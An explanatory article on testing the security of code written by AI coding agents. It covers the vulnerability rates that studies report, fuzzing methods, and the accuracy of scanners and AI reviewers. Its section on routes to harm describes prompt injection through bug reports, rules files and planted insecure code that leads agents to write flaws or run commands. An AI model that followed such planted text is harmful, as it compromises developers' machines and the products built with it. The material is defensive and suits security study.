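# Security testing of code written by AI systems

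## How can code written by an AI become a way in for an attacker?

Security testing of generated code checks whether an attacker could misuse a program that a language model wrote. A language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. That text includes public source code, so the model can also continue programs. "Generated code" means any code that comes from such a model, whether the model works alone or inside a coding agent. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing a project's files and running commands on a computer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

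Much new software now starts as code written by AI. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, developers propose changes through pull requests, which are sets of edits that a reviewer accepts or rejects. Agents started over 40% of pull requests there in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. As Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, the figure covers pull requests whose first draft came from an agent that GitHub could detect. It therefore doesn't measure the share of lines written by AI, and GitHub treats it as a minimum. The share also depends heavily on where one looks. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found signs of AI involvement in only 5.32% of commits (saved changes) to critical open-source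 packages in July 2026, though that count relies on visible signs, such as a developer's own declaration, and presumably misses undisclosed AI use.

### How a request becomes a program

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. The model's context is everything it reads before it writes, including the request, any project files and the output of any tools.

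*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) made this point about GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that completed code as a programmer typed. Copilot produced the continuation that best matched the code before it, which was not necessarily the most secure code or the best by any other measure that matters. Developers have since trained their models much harder on whether the code works, so "most likely continuation" describes a 2026 system less accurately than a 2021 one, but code that works can still be insecure.

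The software usually picks the next token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, so one early difference can change the rest of the program. For example, Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot to finish a small web page that greets a visitor by name, taking the name from the web address. One suggestion put the name into the page unchanged, so a script in place of the name would run in the visitor's browser. The next suggestion in Copilot's ranking greeted ordinary visitors the same way but first passed the name through a function that turns scripts into harmless text.

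With a coding agent there are more places for runs to diverge. The agent opens some files and skips others, tries to build the project, reads the error messages and edits again, and the output of each step joins the context for the next one. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, write this as

y ~ A(R, t, p)

where R is the repository (the project's files), t the task, p any extra instructions, A the agent and y the code that comes out. The sign "~" means that y is a draw from a range of possible results. So a request does not fix a program. It fixes a spread of programs, and some of them may be secure while others are not.

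This gives a tester two jobs. One is to check a finished program y for vulnerabilities, and the other is to estimate how often, and under what conditions, the generator A produces a vulnerable program. Finding no vulnerabilities in one program is only weak evidence that the next one generated from the same request will be secure.

### One importer, two archives

An example from Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary: a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a crafted one write outside its folder. An archive is a single file that bundles many others, such as a zip or tar file. Suppose a company asks an agent for a feature that lets customers upload an archive and unpacks it on the company's server. The heart of the result might look like this:

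```
folder = "/srv/app/uploads"
for entry in archive:
    path = folder + "/" + entry.name
    write(path, entry.contents)
```

For an entry named `report.txt`, the importer writes to `/srv/app/uploads/report.txt`, as intended. But whoever made the archive chose the names in it, and two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder". An entry named `../settings.py` is therefore written to `/srv/app/settings.py`, replacing the application's own settings with the uploader's file. If the application loads its settings as code, the uploader's code runs on the server the next time the application starts. A safer importer works out where each path leads before writing, and rejects any that ends outside the uploads folder.

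The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner did not intend. The crafted archive is an exploit, an input (or sometimes a whole program) that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

People use two catalogues to describe such flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is a numbered list of types of software weakness. Writing outside the intended folder falls under CWE-22, path traversal. A CVE identifies one publicly recorded vulnerability in a particular product. If the importer shipped in a commercial product and someone reported the flaw, it could receive its own CVE, but its type would still be CWE-22.

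A functional test checks intended behaviour. The importer above passes a test that uploads an ordinary archive and looks for its files in the uploads folder. An exploit test attacks the running program and checks for an observable harmful effect. In this case it would upload the crafted archive and look for a new or altered file outside that folder, and the importer fails. Someone who ran only the functional test, or only tried the feature by hand, would have no reason to suspect a vulnerability.

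Every test needs an oracle, the rule or procedure that decides whether the test passed. A functional oracle might check that `report.txt` exists and has the right contents, while a security oracle might check that nothing outside the uploads folder has changed. Sun and colleagues point out that a successful attack proves the vulnerability is there, but an unsuccessful one cannot rule out a flaw that the test missed or a flaw of another kind. For example, an importer that rejects double dots might still unpack a link that points out of the folder.

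### Three routes to harm

An attacker can profit from generated code by three routes, which differ mostly in what the attacker has to control.

**The model makes an ordinary mistake.** The importer is an example. The attacker is anyone who can send input to the finished program, which for a public website means anyone. They control only that input. They have never seen the request given to the model, and may not know that a model wrote the code. They gain access to whatever the flawed program can reach, such as other customers' files, a database, or perhaps the whole server.

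Such mistakes are easy to miss because users seldom mention security when they ask for code. Wu and colleagues describe how the user usually states what the software should do, and the agent decides, without discussion, how the code treats untrusted input or who may see which data. The user then checks that the feature works but rarely reads the code.

The evidence that models make these mistakes goes back to a 2021 study of Copilot, which is now dated but set the pattern for much later work. Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 incomplete programs, each stopping at a point where a naive continuation could introduce a particular weakness. They asked Copilot for up to 25 continuations of each and obtained 1,689 valid programs. They checked these for the weakness in question with GitHub's CodeQL, which searches code for insecure patterns without running it, and read the code themselves where CodeQL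 could not help. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable.

The rates behind this average varied widely. In the main group of scenarios, which drew on MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, half of the C programs were vulnerable (258 of 513), against 38% of the Python programs (219 of 571). In the three path traversal scenarios, 60% of the programs were vulnerable. One of these scenarios closely resembled the importer. Copilot had to write Python code to unpack a tar archive safely, and all seven valid programs it produced were vulnerable.

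The 40% comes from situations chosen because a mistake was likely, so it is not the share of all Copilot code with a security hole, although people have often quoted it that way. Most everyday code offers no such opening. In other respects the count was lenient, because the researchers checked each program only for the one weakness its scenario was about and gave unfinished code the benefit of the doubt. They did not check whether the programs worked or whether an attacker could exploit them. The tool was also a technical preview that filled gaps in a file, not an agent that explores a whole project. Still, the underlying problem has outlived that tool. Even the strongest of the six agents that Wu and colleagues tested in 2026 wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1% of their tasks, though those tasks were quite different from the Copilot scenarios.

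Programs routinely use ready-made packages from public registries, and models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, warns that attackers watch for these invented names and register malicious packages under them. A developer who then installs the package the model suggested brings the attacker's code into their project.

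**Someone manipulates what the model reads.** An attacker can deliberately cause a flaw that neither the developer nor the maker of the model intended, by planting text that a coding agent will read and treat as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and the attacker may need little access to do it. OWASP lists bug reports, comments on pull requests, README files (the introductory notes of a project), package release notes, error messages and web pages as places where such text can appear. For example, an outsider files a bug report with hidden instructions in it, a developer asks the agent to fix the bug, and the agent reads the instructions along with the description.

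An attacker who controls part of the model's context can try to make it write a vulnerability of their choosing into somebody else's product. The flaw has to survive review, and the attacker still has to exploit it as they would an ordinary mistake, but they know where to look. An investigator might also find it hard to tell the planted flaw from an accident, since models write plenty of insecure code without an attacker's influence.

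Many agents start their work by loading a rules file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, where a team records its conventions. An attacker who plants a line in this file can steer everything the agent writes in that project from then on. OWASP therefore advises teams to review changes to these files as strictly as changes to the systems that build and release their software.

An attacker could plant insecure code rather than an instruction. In one part of the Copilot study, Pearce and colleagues varied the context around a single database task. With the standard prompt, 6 of 25 programs were open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. When they added a separate, secure database function to the same file, none of 18 programs were vulnerable. When the added function was insecure, 17 of 18 were. The samples were small, the tool is old, and the study tested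 the effect of context rather than a deliberate attack, but Sun and colleagues note that an attacker who planted vulnerable code would be using the same mechanism.

**The system runs the code it has written.** In this case, the attacker may not need a vulnerability in the generated code. For example, a service might answer questions about a spreadsheet by writing a short program and running it on the company's server. If a customer asks for the server's stored passwords instead of the average of a column, the service might write a program that reads them out. That program would do exactly what the customer asked, so someone checking it for a missing check or a careless query could find no flaw. The security problem is who can make requests and how much the server lets the program access.

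Anyone who can influence the prompt can therefore influence what the machine executes. In the spreadsheet service, the attacker is a customer who controls the request. With a coding agent on a developer's laptop, the attacker is more likely to be an outsider who uses planted text, as before. According to OWASP, many developers let their agents run commands with all of the developer's own permissions and without asking for approval each time. A planted instruction can then take effect within the session, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a flaw to pass review and reach a released product. The attacker also gains more. OWASP likens the potential damage to that of a compromised developer's computer, which may well hold source code, passwords for cloud services and the right to publish changes.

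Some agents run with no developer present. Organisations use them to review each incoming pull request automatically, often on a system that holds the organisation's secret keys. On a public project, an outsider can open a pull request and so choose text that the agent will read.

Taking away an agent's permission to run commands does not fully prevent an attacker from using it to run them. Many projects contain scripts that run automatically when somebody installs, builds or tests the project, and a coding agent can edit those scripts like any other file. A command the agent adds will run later, on the machine of the next person who triggers the script.

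## How does testing a known interface differ from testing code an AI will write?

Security testers have a method for attacking software with documented inputs and outputs. It finds real flaws in large services, but each step relies on something that a tester of a code generator may not have.

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that other programs can send to a piece of software. Most web services offer a REST API, in which each request names an action and a path. For example, `GET /posts/7` reads blog post 7, `POST /posts` creates a new post and `DELETE /posts/7` removes post 7. The service returns a status code and often some data. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s mean the service rejected the request (403 for "forbidden", 404 for "not found"), and codes in the 500s mean the service itself failed.

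Developers often describe a service in a specification, a file that lists its paths, the inputs each path accepts and the responses to expect. The usual format is OpenAPI, formerly called Swagger. A service has a known interface if it has a specification and its inputs and outputs stay the same from day to day.

### From a specification to a regression test

Fuzzing means automatically generating many tests, typically with random or unexpected inputs, to find crashes and security flaws. RESTler, a tool from Microsoft Research and Columbia University, was the first fuzzer for REST APIs to build sequences of requests in which later requests use the results of earlier ones. *RESTler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2021) explains this approach with a small blog service that accepts five types of request.

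RESTler first turns the specification into a grammar, a set of templates for valid requests. Each template has fixed parts, such as the path, and blanks to fill in. RESTler also infers which requests depend on others. According to the specification, creating a post returns an `id`, and reading, changing or deleting a post requires one, so RESTler creates a post first. A fuzzer that guessed the `id` would almost always get "not found" and would rarely reach the code that runs when the post exists.

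RESTler then builds longer and longer sequences. It fills each blank from a small dictionary of values, which might contain 0, 1 and -10 for a whole number, and an ordinary word, an empty string and a very long string for text. In outline, the procedure is:

```
sequences = [empty sequence]
repeat until the maximum length:
    for each sequence, and each request whose inputs it can supply:
        for each combination of dictionary values:
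            send the sequence, then the new request
            code in the 200s:  keep the longer sequence
            code 500:          report a bug
            anything else:     discard it
```

RESTler uses the status code to guide its search, extending only the sequences that the service accepted. It also uses the code as its oracle. A code of 500 ("Internal Server Error") usually means that the program hit an error its developers had not planned for. One flaw can cause hundreds of such errors, so RESTler groups them. If a failing sequence ends with a shorter sequence that has already failed, RESTler puts both in the same group.

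The last step is to keep each failure as a regression test, which developers rerun after every change to check that the bug has not come back. Newer tools write these tests automatically. EvoMaster, an open-source fuzzer, saves each fault as a small program in Java, Kotlin, Python or JavaScript. In *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks*, Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026) have it add a comment above the request that exposed the fault. Testers can also compare versions of a service. *MINER* (2023) describes earlier work that ran RESTler against different versions of an API and looked for differences in the recorded traffic.

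### What interface fuzzing finds

Atlidakis and colleagues planted a bug in the blog service that appeared only when a request reused a value from an earlier response. Without the inferred dependencies, RESTler missed the bug, and its tests never covered more than 130 lines of the service's code. With the dependencies but without feedback from the responses, RESTler needed over 4,600 tests and 1,750 seconds to cover about 150 lines. With both, it covered the same amount in under 800 tests and 179 seconds, and found the bug.

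They then ran the tool on their own copy of GitLab, a widely used code-hosting service whose back end has over 376,000 lines of code, and found 28 new bugs. One appeared when a user copied a change to a branch whose name was an empty string. To trigger another, a user had to create a project, create a branch in it, delete the project and quickly edit the branch. Atlidakis and colleagues also found bugs in all four Microsoft cloud services they tried. The services' owners confirmed and fixed all of these bugs.

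A 500 error is not necessarily a vulnerability, however. In *REST-ler*, an earlier version of the paper, Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk (2018) judged that their GitLab bugs could range in severity from crashes to access control flaws. Many vulnerabilities also produce no error. For example, a service that sends one customer's records to another returns 200, the status code for success.

The same researchers later added rules for cases like this. In *Checking Security Properties of Cloud Service REST APIs* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk), the fuzzer also checks that:

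- nobody can reach a resource after its deletion;
- a failed attempt to create a resource leaves nothing behind;
- nobody can reach a resource through the wrong parent;
- one user cannot reach another user's resources.

To test the third rule, the fuzzer created two messages in an Office 365 service, replied to the first, and then tried to edit the reply through the second message's address. The service allowed the edit when it should have rejected it. Across nearly a dozen Microsoft services, about a third of the bugs were violations of these rules and the rest were 500 errors.

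More fuzzers have appeared since then. For example, the tool in *WuppieFuzz* (2025) can guide its search by tracking which code each input reaches. Yet Sahin and colleagues report in their 2026 survey of earlier work that the 500 error is still the most common oracle. They added nine oracles, seven of them for authentication, access control and leaked information, and found security faults in several of the 52 APIs they tested. They point out that the rule that one user may never reach another's resources was too strict, because an administrator often may. An OpenAPI file can't express who may do what, so their method infers it from the refusals that the service sends to at least two users during fuzzing.

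Testing a known interface still takes human work. Engineers at the carmaker Volkswagen have used the fuzzer EvoMaster since 2023, and Arcuri, Poth and colleagues (2026), in *Fuzzing REST APIs in Industry*, report that its tests were still not as good as handwritten ones. The engineers most needed a way to help the fuzzer, for instance by giving it the ids of users who existed in the test database. When EvoMaster's developers added this feature, it had no effect at first because the engineers' specifications contained mistakes. A misplaced entry in a specification can look fine to a person, but the fuzzer ignores it without warning.

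### What changes when the program does not exist yet

Testers who fuzz an interface assume that the program behind it stays the same. Atlidakis and colleagues restarted GitLab between experiments so that each run began from the same state. When they repeated their later experiments on live Microsoft services, the results hardly varied. A coding agent may produce a new program each time it runs, so there is no single program to restart.

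It also assumes a documented interface. If a service has no specification, RESTler's user can write the grammar by hand. That is reasonable for GitLab but much less so for a hundred generated programs, each with its own paths and parameter names. The tester could ask the agent to write a specification for each program, but then the description of the interface comes from the system under test. If the agent leaves out a route, the fuzzer will not test it. Ordinary APIs have this problem too, and one of the oracles from Sahin and colleagues looks for endpoints (combinations of an action and a path) that are hidden but still accessible.

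The tester also has to know what "secure" means for the program. General rules such as "a deleted file must stay deleted" apply to almost any service, but access rules differ between programs. Broken object level authorization, where users can reach records that they should not, ranked first in OWASP's 2023 list of API vulnerabilities. Whether a particular access counts as a violation depends on the program's policy. A tester can ask GitLab's owners what their policy is, but when an agent wrote the program from one sentence, quite possibly nobody has decided on one. Inferring the policy from the requests that the program refuses doesn't help much either, because a program without access checks allows every request.

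The attacker in these tests only sends requests to the running service, so RESTler needs to see only requests and responses. An attacker who plants text in the agent's context acts earlier, before the program is finished. Fuzzing the finished program might expose the resulting flaw, but it would not show where the flaw came from or that the next program is also at risk. If the planted text made the agent run a harmful command while it worked, the finished program might contain no sign of it.

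Finally, developers tend to treat a pass as valid until someone edits the code. This is roughly right for ordinary software, although a change in a library or server setting can also make it vulnerable. A pass doesn't carry over to a generator's next run, because the generator writes new code. An estimate of the generator's error rate can also go out of date when the vendor updates the model, a colleague changes the rules file or the project's existing code changes.

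### One request, three download services

Suppose the company with the document importer now gives its agent another request: "Let customers download the files they have uploaded." The files are still in `/srv/app/uploads`, one folder below the application's `settings.py`. Three runs of the agent produce three programs:

```
Program A    GET /download?file=NAME
             return read("/srv/app/uploads/" + NAME)

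Program B    POST /files/fetch, with NAME in the body of the request
             return read("/srv/app/uploads/" + NAME)

Program C    GET /documents/NUMBER
             look NUMBER up in the database
             return the file stored under that entry
```

All three pass a functional test in which a person uploads a file and downloads it again through the program's web page. A and B have the same path traversal flaw. Anyone who sends `../settings.py` as the name gets the application's settings, including any passwords in them. C does not have this flaw, because the customer supplies only a number and the program chose the file's location.

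A tester who has seen program A writes a security test for it. The test puts a secret word into `settings.py`, sends `GET /download?file=../settings.py`, and fails the program if the response contains that word. Otherwise the program passes.

Program A returns the settings and fails the test, as it should. Program B has no route called `/download`, so it returns 404 and passes. This is a false pass, because the attack never reached the flawed line. Program C also returns 404 and passes. That verdict is correct for path traversal, but the test produced no evidence for it.

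A 404 is hard to interpret even when the tester has the right address. It might mean that the file doesn't exist or that the program has blocked the attack. Sahin and colleagues note that the HTTP standard also lets a server answer "not found" to hide a file that the user isn't allowed to see. RESTler's basic search treats any code in the 400s as an invalid request and doesn't report it, and a 404 is the correct answer under its rule about deleted resources. This is sensible with a known interface, because the paths come from the specification and a 404 rarely means that the tester has the wrong address.

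The error can distort a comparison between models. The share of programs that fail the test is

share that fail = share that are vulnerable × share of the vulnerable ones that the test reaches

Suppose a model writes 100 download services, of which 30 look like A, 50 like B and 20 like C. Then 80% are vulnerable, but the test reports only 30% because it misses vulnerable services that don't use the route name the tester expected. A second model writes 60 like A and 40 like C. It is safer, with 60% vulnerable, but it looks twice as bad as the first because all of its vulnerable services use the expected name and the test reports every one.

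A partial remedy is to check first that the test can work at all. Before the attack, the test uploads an ordinary file and downloads it through the same route. If that fails, the test reports "inconclusive" instead of "pass". Sahin and colleagues take a similar precaution against false alarms. When a logged-in user gets a reply that they are not logged in, EvoMaster reports a fault only if the same login has worked on another endpoint that demonstrably requires one. For the download services, the upload check would change the verdicts on B and C from "pass" to "inconclusive". Those verdicts would be accurate, but two of the three programs would remain untested. A person or tool would still have to find the route in each program and adapt the attack to it.

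Testers can also define the interface before the agent starts. Sun and colleagues give the agent an OpenAPI specification so that exploits written in advance can target the right endpoints. This makes the results comparable, but it tests how securely the agent writes code from a detailed specification, which may differ from how securely it writes code from a one-sentence request.

Program C may still be insecure. A customer who owns document 17 could ask for document 18, and a path traversal test would not check whether that should be allowed. The original request referred to "the files they have uploaded", so a careful reader would probably conclude that each customer may download only their own. But if the customers are colleagues who share a workspace, the company may have wanted open access.

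### Isn't generated code just code?

One could object that most of these difficulties disappear once the agent has finished, because the company then has one program with one set of routes. A tester can read the code, write down the interface, settle the access policy with the company and run the usual tools. A human programmer might have written the same flaw as the one in program B, and the same test would find it. Two human developers would probably also write different download services from that one-sentence request, and testers fuzz the programs developers write rather than the developers themselves.

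The objection is right about testing the program. In *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Khan (2026) did much as the objection recommends. Khan had three models write web back ends for five common tasks, including file uploads and payments, then tested them with ordinary scanners and manual attacks. The scanners that read the code without running it mainly found configuration problems. The manual attacks found more serious flaws, including ways for users to change restricted data fields. These methods needed no special theory of generated code, and a company about to release a particular program should use them.

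Khan also reports that DeepSeek V3.2, whose programs built successfully at a high rate, produced the most vulnerable code of the three models. This is a claim about a model that generates code. Testing each program more thoroughly would make the claim more accurate, but the tester would need more programs to learn whether the ranking would stay the same if the models wrote them again.

The comparison with human developers fails for a similar reason. A company chooses a model and its standing instructions once, and may then apply them to thousands of requests. It first wants to know which model makes fewer mistakes, whether a line about security in the rules file reduces them, and whether a recent update made things worse. It can't learn any of this by testing a single finished program.

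A company that tests every program before release can still benefit from estimating how often its agent writes vulnerable code, because tests don't catch everything. Suppose an agent writes a vulnerable program in 40% of attempts, and testing catches three quarters of the vulnerable ones, which the developers then repair. The company still releases a vulnerable program in 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% of cases. If it switched to an agent that writes vulnerable programs in 10% of attempts, and the tests worked equally well on its code, the figure would fall to 2.5%. The two kinds of testing complement each other because the final rate depends on both how often the agent writes vulnerable code and how often the tests miss it. Even if the agent's rate is low, any particular program may still be vulnerable.

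| | Testing the program | Testing the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an attacker misuse this code? | How often, and under what conditions, does this model or agent write vulnerable code? |
| What the tester examines | One finished program | Many programs, including repeated runs of the same request |
| Interface | Fixed, and the tester can look it up in a specification or in the code | May differ in every program unless the request prescribes it |
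| Security requirements | The owner can settle them during testing | The tester has to settle them for every task and apply them to every program |
| What the attacker controls | Input to the running program | That input, and possibly part of what the model reads |
| Meaning of "not found" | Usually a refusal or a missing file, once the tester has confirmed the route | Possibly that the attack went to a route this program doesn't have |
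| Result | A list of vulnerabilities | A rate for a particular model, set of instructions and set of tasks |
| What a pass supports | This version withstood these attacks | Similar requests will seldom produce these flaws, though any one program may still contain them |
| When to repeat it | After a change to the code, its libraries or its server | After a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the project files |

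## What do code scanners and AI reviewers catch without running the code?

The exploit test for the download services gave program B a false pass because it attacked an address that B didn't have. Static analysis, which means searching code for insecure patterns without running it, avoids this problem. A scanner reads the source code instead of sending requests, so it can find the same flaw in A and B whatever their routes are called. A language model can also review code by reading it. Both methods take much less effort than attacking every program, but they miss flaws that an attacker can exploit.

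### How a scanner follows untrusted input

The simplest scanners check code against a list of rules. Each rule describes a pattern that is often insecure, such as a call to an outdated encryption function, and the scanner reports every match. Bandit, which scans Python, and Semgrep, which covers many languages, work largely this way.

Pattern rules cope badly with the download services. All three programs read a file, and that is dangerous only if an outsider can choose which file. A rule that reported every file read would bury the real flaw among harmless ones. Data-flow analysis therefore tracks where values come from. Here is program A in more detail:

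```
1  name = request.parameter("file")
2  path = "/srv/app/uploads/" + name
3  data = read(path)
4  return data
```

Line 1 is a source, a place where untrusted input enters the program. Line 3 is a sink, an operation that can do harm if an attacker controls its input. The scanner marks `name` and everything the program computes from it as untrusted. The mark reaches `path` in line 2 and `read` in line 3, so the scanner reports a possible path traversal. In program C the customer's number only selects a database entry, and the mark would normally stop there.

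There may be a guard between the two. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, describe guards as conditions that decide whether execution reaches the sink. Suppose the agent had added this check after line 2:

```
if not path.startswith("/srv/app/uploads/"):
    reject()
```

The check does not stop the attack, though it looks sensible. If the customer sends `../settings.py`, the path becomes `/srv/app/uploads/../settings.py`, which still starts with the required text. The program would have to work out where the path leads before checking it, as the safer importer does. A scanner that accepts any such comparison as a guard will clear the program, but one that accepts none will also report programs whose checks work.

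Scanners can also lose track of a value when it passes through a library that their rules don't cover, or when one service stores it and another reads it later. Missing access checks are even harder to detect. If program C gives document 18 to the owner of document 17, every line in the program is ordinary code, but it never checks whether the customer owns the document.

### How often the alarms are right

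Two measures describe how well a scanner does:

precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms

recall = correct alarms ÷ all vulnerable programs

Low precision wastes people's time on false alarms, and low recall leaves vulnerabilities undetected. To calculate either, a tester needs another way to find out which programs are vulnerable.

Yu and colleagues used exploits for this. Their benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 coding tasks based on real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Six models produced 28,984 solutions that passed the functional tests. The researchers scanned each one with CodeQL and Joern, using queries for the type of weakness in question, and separately attacked it with an exploit. The two verdicts disagreed on 36.8% of the solutions:

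| | Exploit failed | Exploit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm from static analysis | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Alarm from static analysis | 1,901 | 13,167 |

Of the 15,068 solutions that static analysis flagged, the exploits broke 13,167, a precision of 0.87. The exploits broke 21,945 solutions in total, so recall was 0.60 and static analysis missed 40% of the solutions that could be broken this way. The misses included checks that were off by one, for example at the end of a block of memory. Overall, the scanners flagged 52% of the solutions as vulnerable, while the exploits broke 76%.

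A clean scan was weak evidence of security in this test. Of the 13,916 solutions the scanners didn't flag, 63% were exploitable, compared with 76% of all solutions. The test also favoured the scanners by telling them which weakness to look for, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. The same queries missed only 17% of the original vulnerable versions of the code, so a scanner's record on known flaws may be a poor guide to its performance on newly generated ones.

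The 87% precision figure also needs care, because it depends on how common vulnerabilities are. The scanners raised an alarm on 27% of the solutions that withstood the exploit. If they kept that rate and the same recall in a company where 100 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, they would raise 60 correct alarms and 243 false ones, and precision would fall to about 20%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some of the 27% may have real flaws that the exploit failed to trigger. When the researchers tried variants of the exploits on 40 tasks, they broke 7.3% of the solutions that had withstood the original attack. The queries raised a false alarm 13% of the time on the officially repaired versions of the code, where false alarms are easier to recognise.

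Errors like these can distort comparisons between models or methods because they don't affect all of them equally. Yu and colleagues compared 13 methods of choosing what a model reads before it writes code, and ranked them by the security of the resulting code. The scanner and exploit rankings had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This implies that the two rankings ordered roughly one pair of methods in five differently. Scanner results favoured a method that supplies general security knowledge from vulnerability databases, while exploit results favoured one that traces the path from source to sink in the project itself and shows the model the guards along it. Yu and colleagues conclude that scanners alone would have rewarded code that merely contains defensive patterns. In one of their tasks, some solutions checked the user's permission only after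 processing the request. The check on `path` above is also a pattern of this kind.

### What scanners clear

The choice of scanner also changes the result. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, ran three scanners on the same programs, written by a small open model fine-tuned to write secure code. CodeQL rated about 99% secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. Even with an extended set of rules, CodeQL reported nothing for a program that ran a user-supplied shell script without checking it for malicious commands. Dai and colleagues then read 44 programs themselves and found that each scanner had missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them.

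They also show that code can pass a scan by doing nothing. They asked a model for code that creates files with random numbers in them, and it wrote a working program with a path traversal flaw. When they applied a technique meant to make the code more secure, the model returned a nearly empty function. A scanner has nothing to report in such a function, so a scan result means little unless the code also passes functional tests.

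In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) asked how much of the code that passes a scan is exploitable. They collected 1,355 Python files from three datasets for security research. One was SecurityEval, an early test set for code-writing models such as Copilot. It covers 75 types of weakness, according to Kharma, Choi and colleagues (2025) in *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code*. The scanners Bandit and Semgrep together flagged 701 of the files and cleared the other 654.

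The researchers then had a language model, GPT-5.4-nano, check each of the 654 cleared files for weaknesses five times. They kept any weakness it reported in at least three of the five checks, which left 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files. A second agent, running on the same model, wrote an exploit for each one and ran it in an isolated container, again five times. This confirmed a weakness in 83 files. Including files with only partial evidence, the total was 95 of 654, or 14.5%.

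This figure isn't the scanners' miss rate, because the researchers didn't attack the 701 flagged files and so couldn't count how many of those were exploitable. It also probably leaves out some exploitable files, since the agent never attacked the 419 in which the model suspected nothing. The figure is much lower than the 63% for cleared solutions in CASE-Bench, but the two studies used different code, scanners and exploits, so the gap is weak evidence of which scanners are better.

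The 14.5% figure could also be too high. The same small model both proposed and confirmed the flaws, so one misunderstanding could pass both stages, and no human expert checked its verdicts. The model confirmed all 29 flaws it proposed in two categories of weak random numbers, but Pourleyli and colleagues point out that "exploiting" these often meant little more than showing that the program used a random number generator unsuited to security. These cases look more like gaps in the scanners' rules than flaws that appear only when the program runs, and Bandit did report one of the two categories elsewhere in the collection.

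The files also come from benchmarks full of risky or deliberately vulnerable code. One dataset, RedCode, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. In SecurityEval, which is closer to ordinary programming tasks, the agent confirmed 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses. The study shows that files cleared by two scanners can be exploitable, but the 14.5% shouldn't be applied to the code a company's agent writes.

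### Review by a language model

A language model doesn't need a separate rule for each flaw, so it might catch a missing access check that no scanner has a rule for. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested this at their employer, Airbnb, using vulnerabilities that the company had confirmed and fixed, whoever had written the code. A review agent either reviewed the pull request that had introduced the flaw (40 cases) or searched the project as it stood just before the fix (49 cases). The agent could read and search files but couldn't run anything, and it wasn't told whether there was a flaw. A second model decided whether acting on the agent's findings would have largely removed the known vulnerability.

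| Reviewing model | Found in the pull request | Found in the project |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

These percentages measure recall. Each comes from a single run on a few dozen cases, so GPT-5.5's 52.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 67%. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the only clear difference between models was that GPT-5.5 found more than Opus 4.7 in pull requests. GPT-5.5 was also the judge and may have favoured its own findings.

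The whole-project and pull-request tests differed in more than the amount of code to search, so the higher numbers for whole projects don't show that a larger search is easier. For whole projects, the agent started from a list of modified files, presumably those that the fix had changed, and the researchers had dropped cases where a model that knew about the flaw couldn't clearly detect it. For pull requests, the agent was told to report only problems the change had introduced and to prefer missing a theoretical issue over raising a false alarm. Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files. Many of these were small changes, such as a new setting, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri say access flaws often slip in through such changes.

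The models missed some flaws even after reading the code that contained them. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 called a piece of code unconventional, while GPT-5.5 recognized that it let anyone perform a privileged operation without logging in. In three others, GPT-5.5 opened the file containing an unsafe call to a data-loading library and reported nothing, though Sonnet 4.6 caught this kind of flaw reliably. A scanner with a rule for that call would presumably have caught it every time.

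The Airbnb study did not measure precision. When Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw in a project, it still reported five other problems on average. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri regard these as real vulnerabilities, but nobody confirmed them, so some could be false alarms. Dai and colleagues checked for false alarms in generated code and put the rate at nearly 50% for two open models from 2024. One of these models warned that a program leaked sensitive data into its logs, but the program wrote no logs. Newer models may well do better. Outside security, too, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

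Having more models vote doesn't necessarily help. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, including some told to argue the opposite, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a vulnerability that did not exist. The paper recommends testing such claims empirically, and reports that a single test settled a case that adversarial argument had not. False alarms also burden the people who receive them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, ended their rewards programme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

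### Shared blind spots and misleading comments

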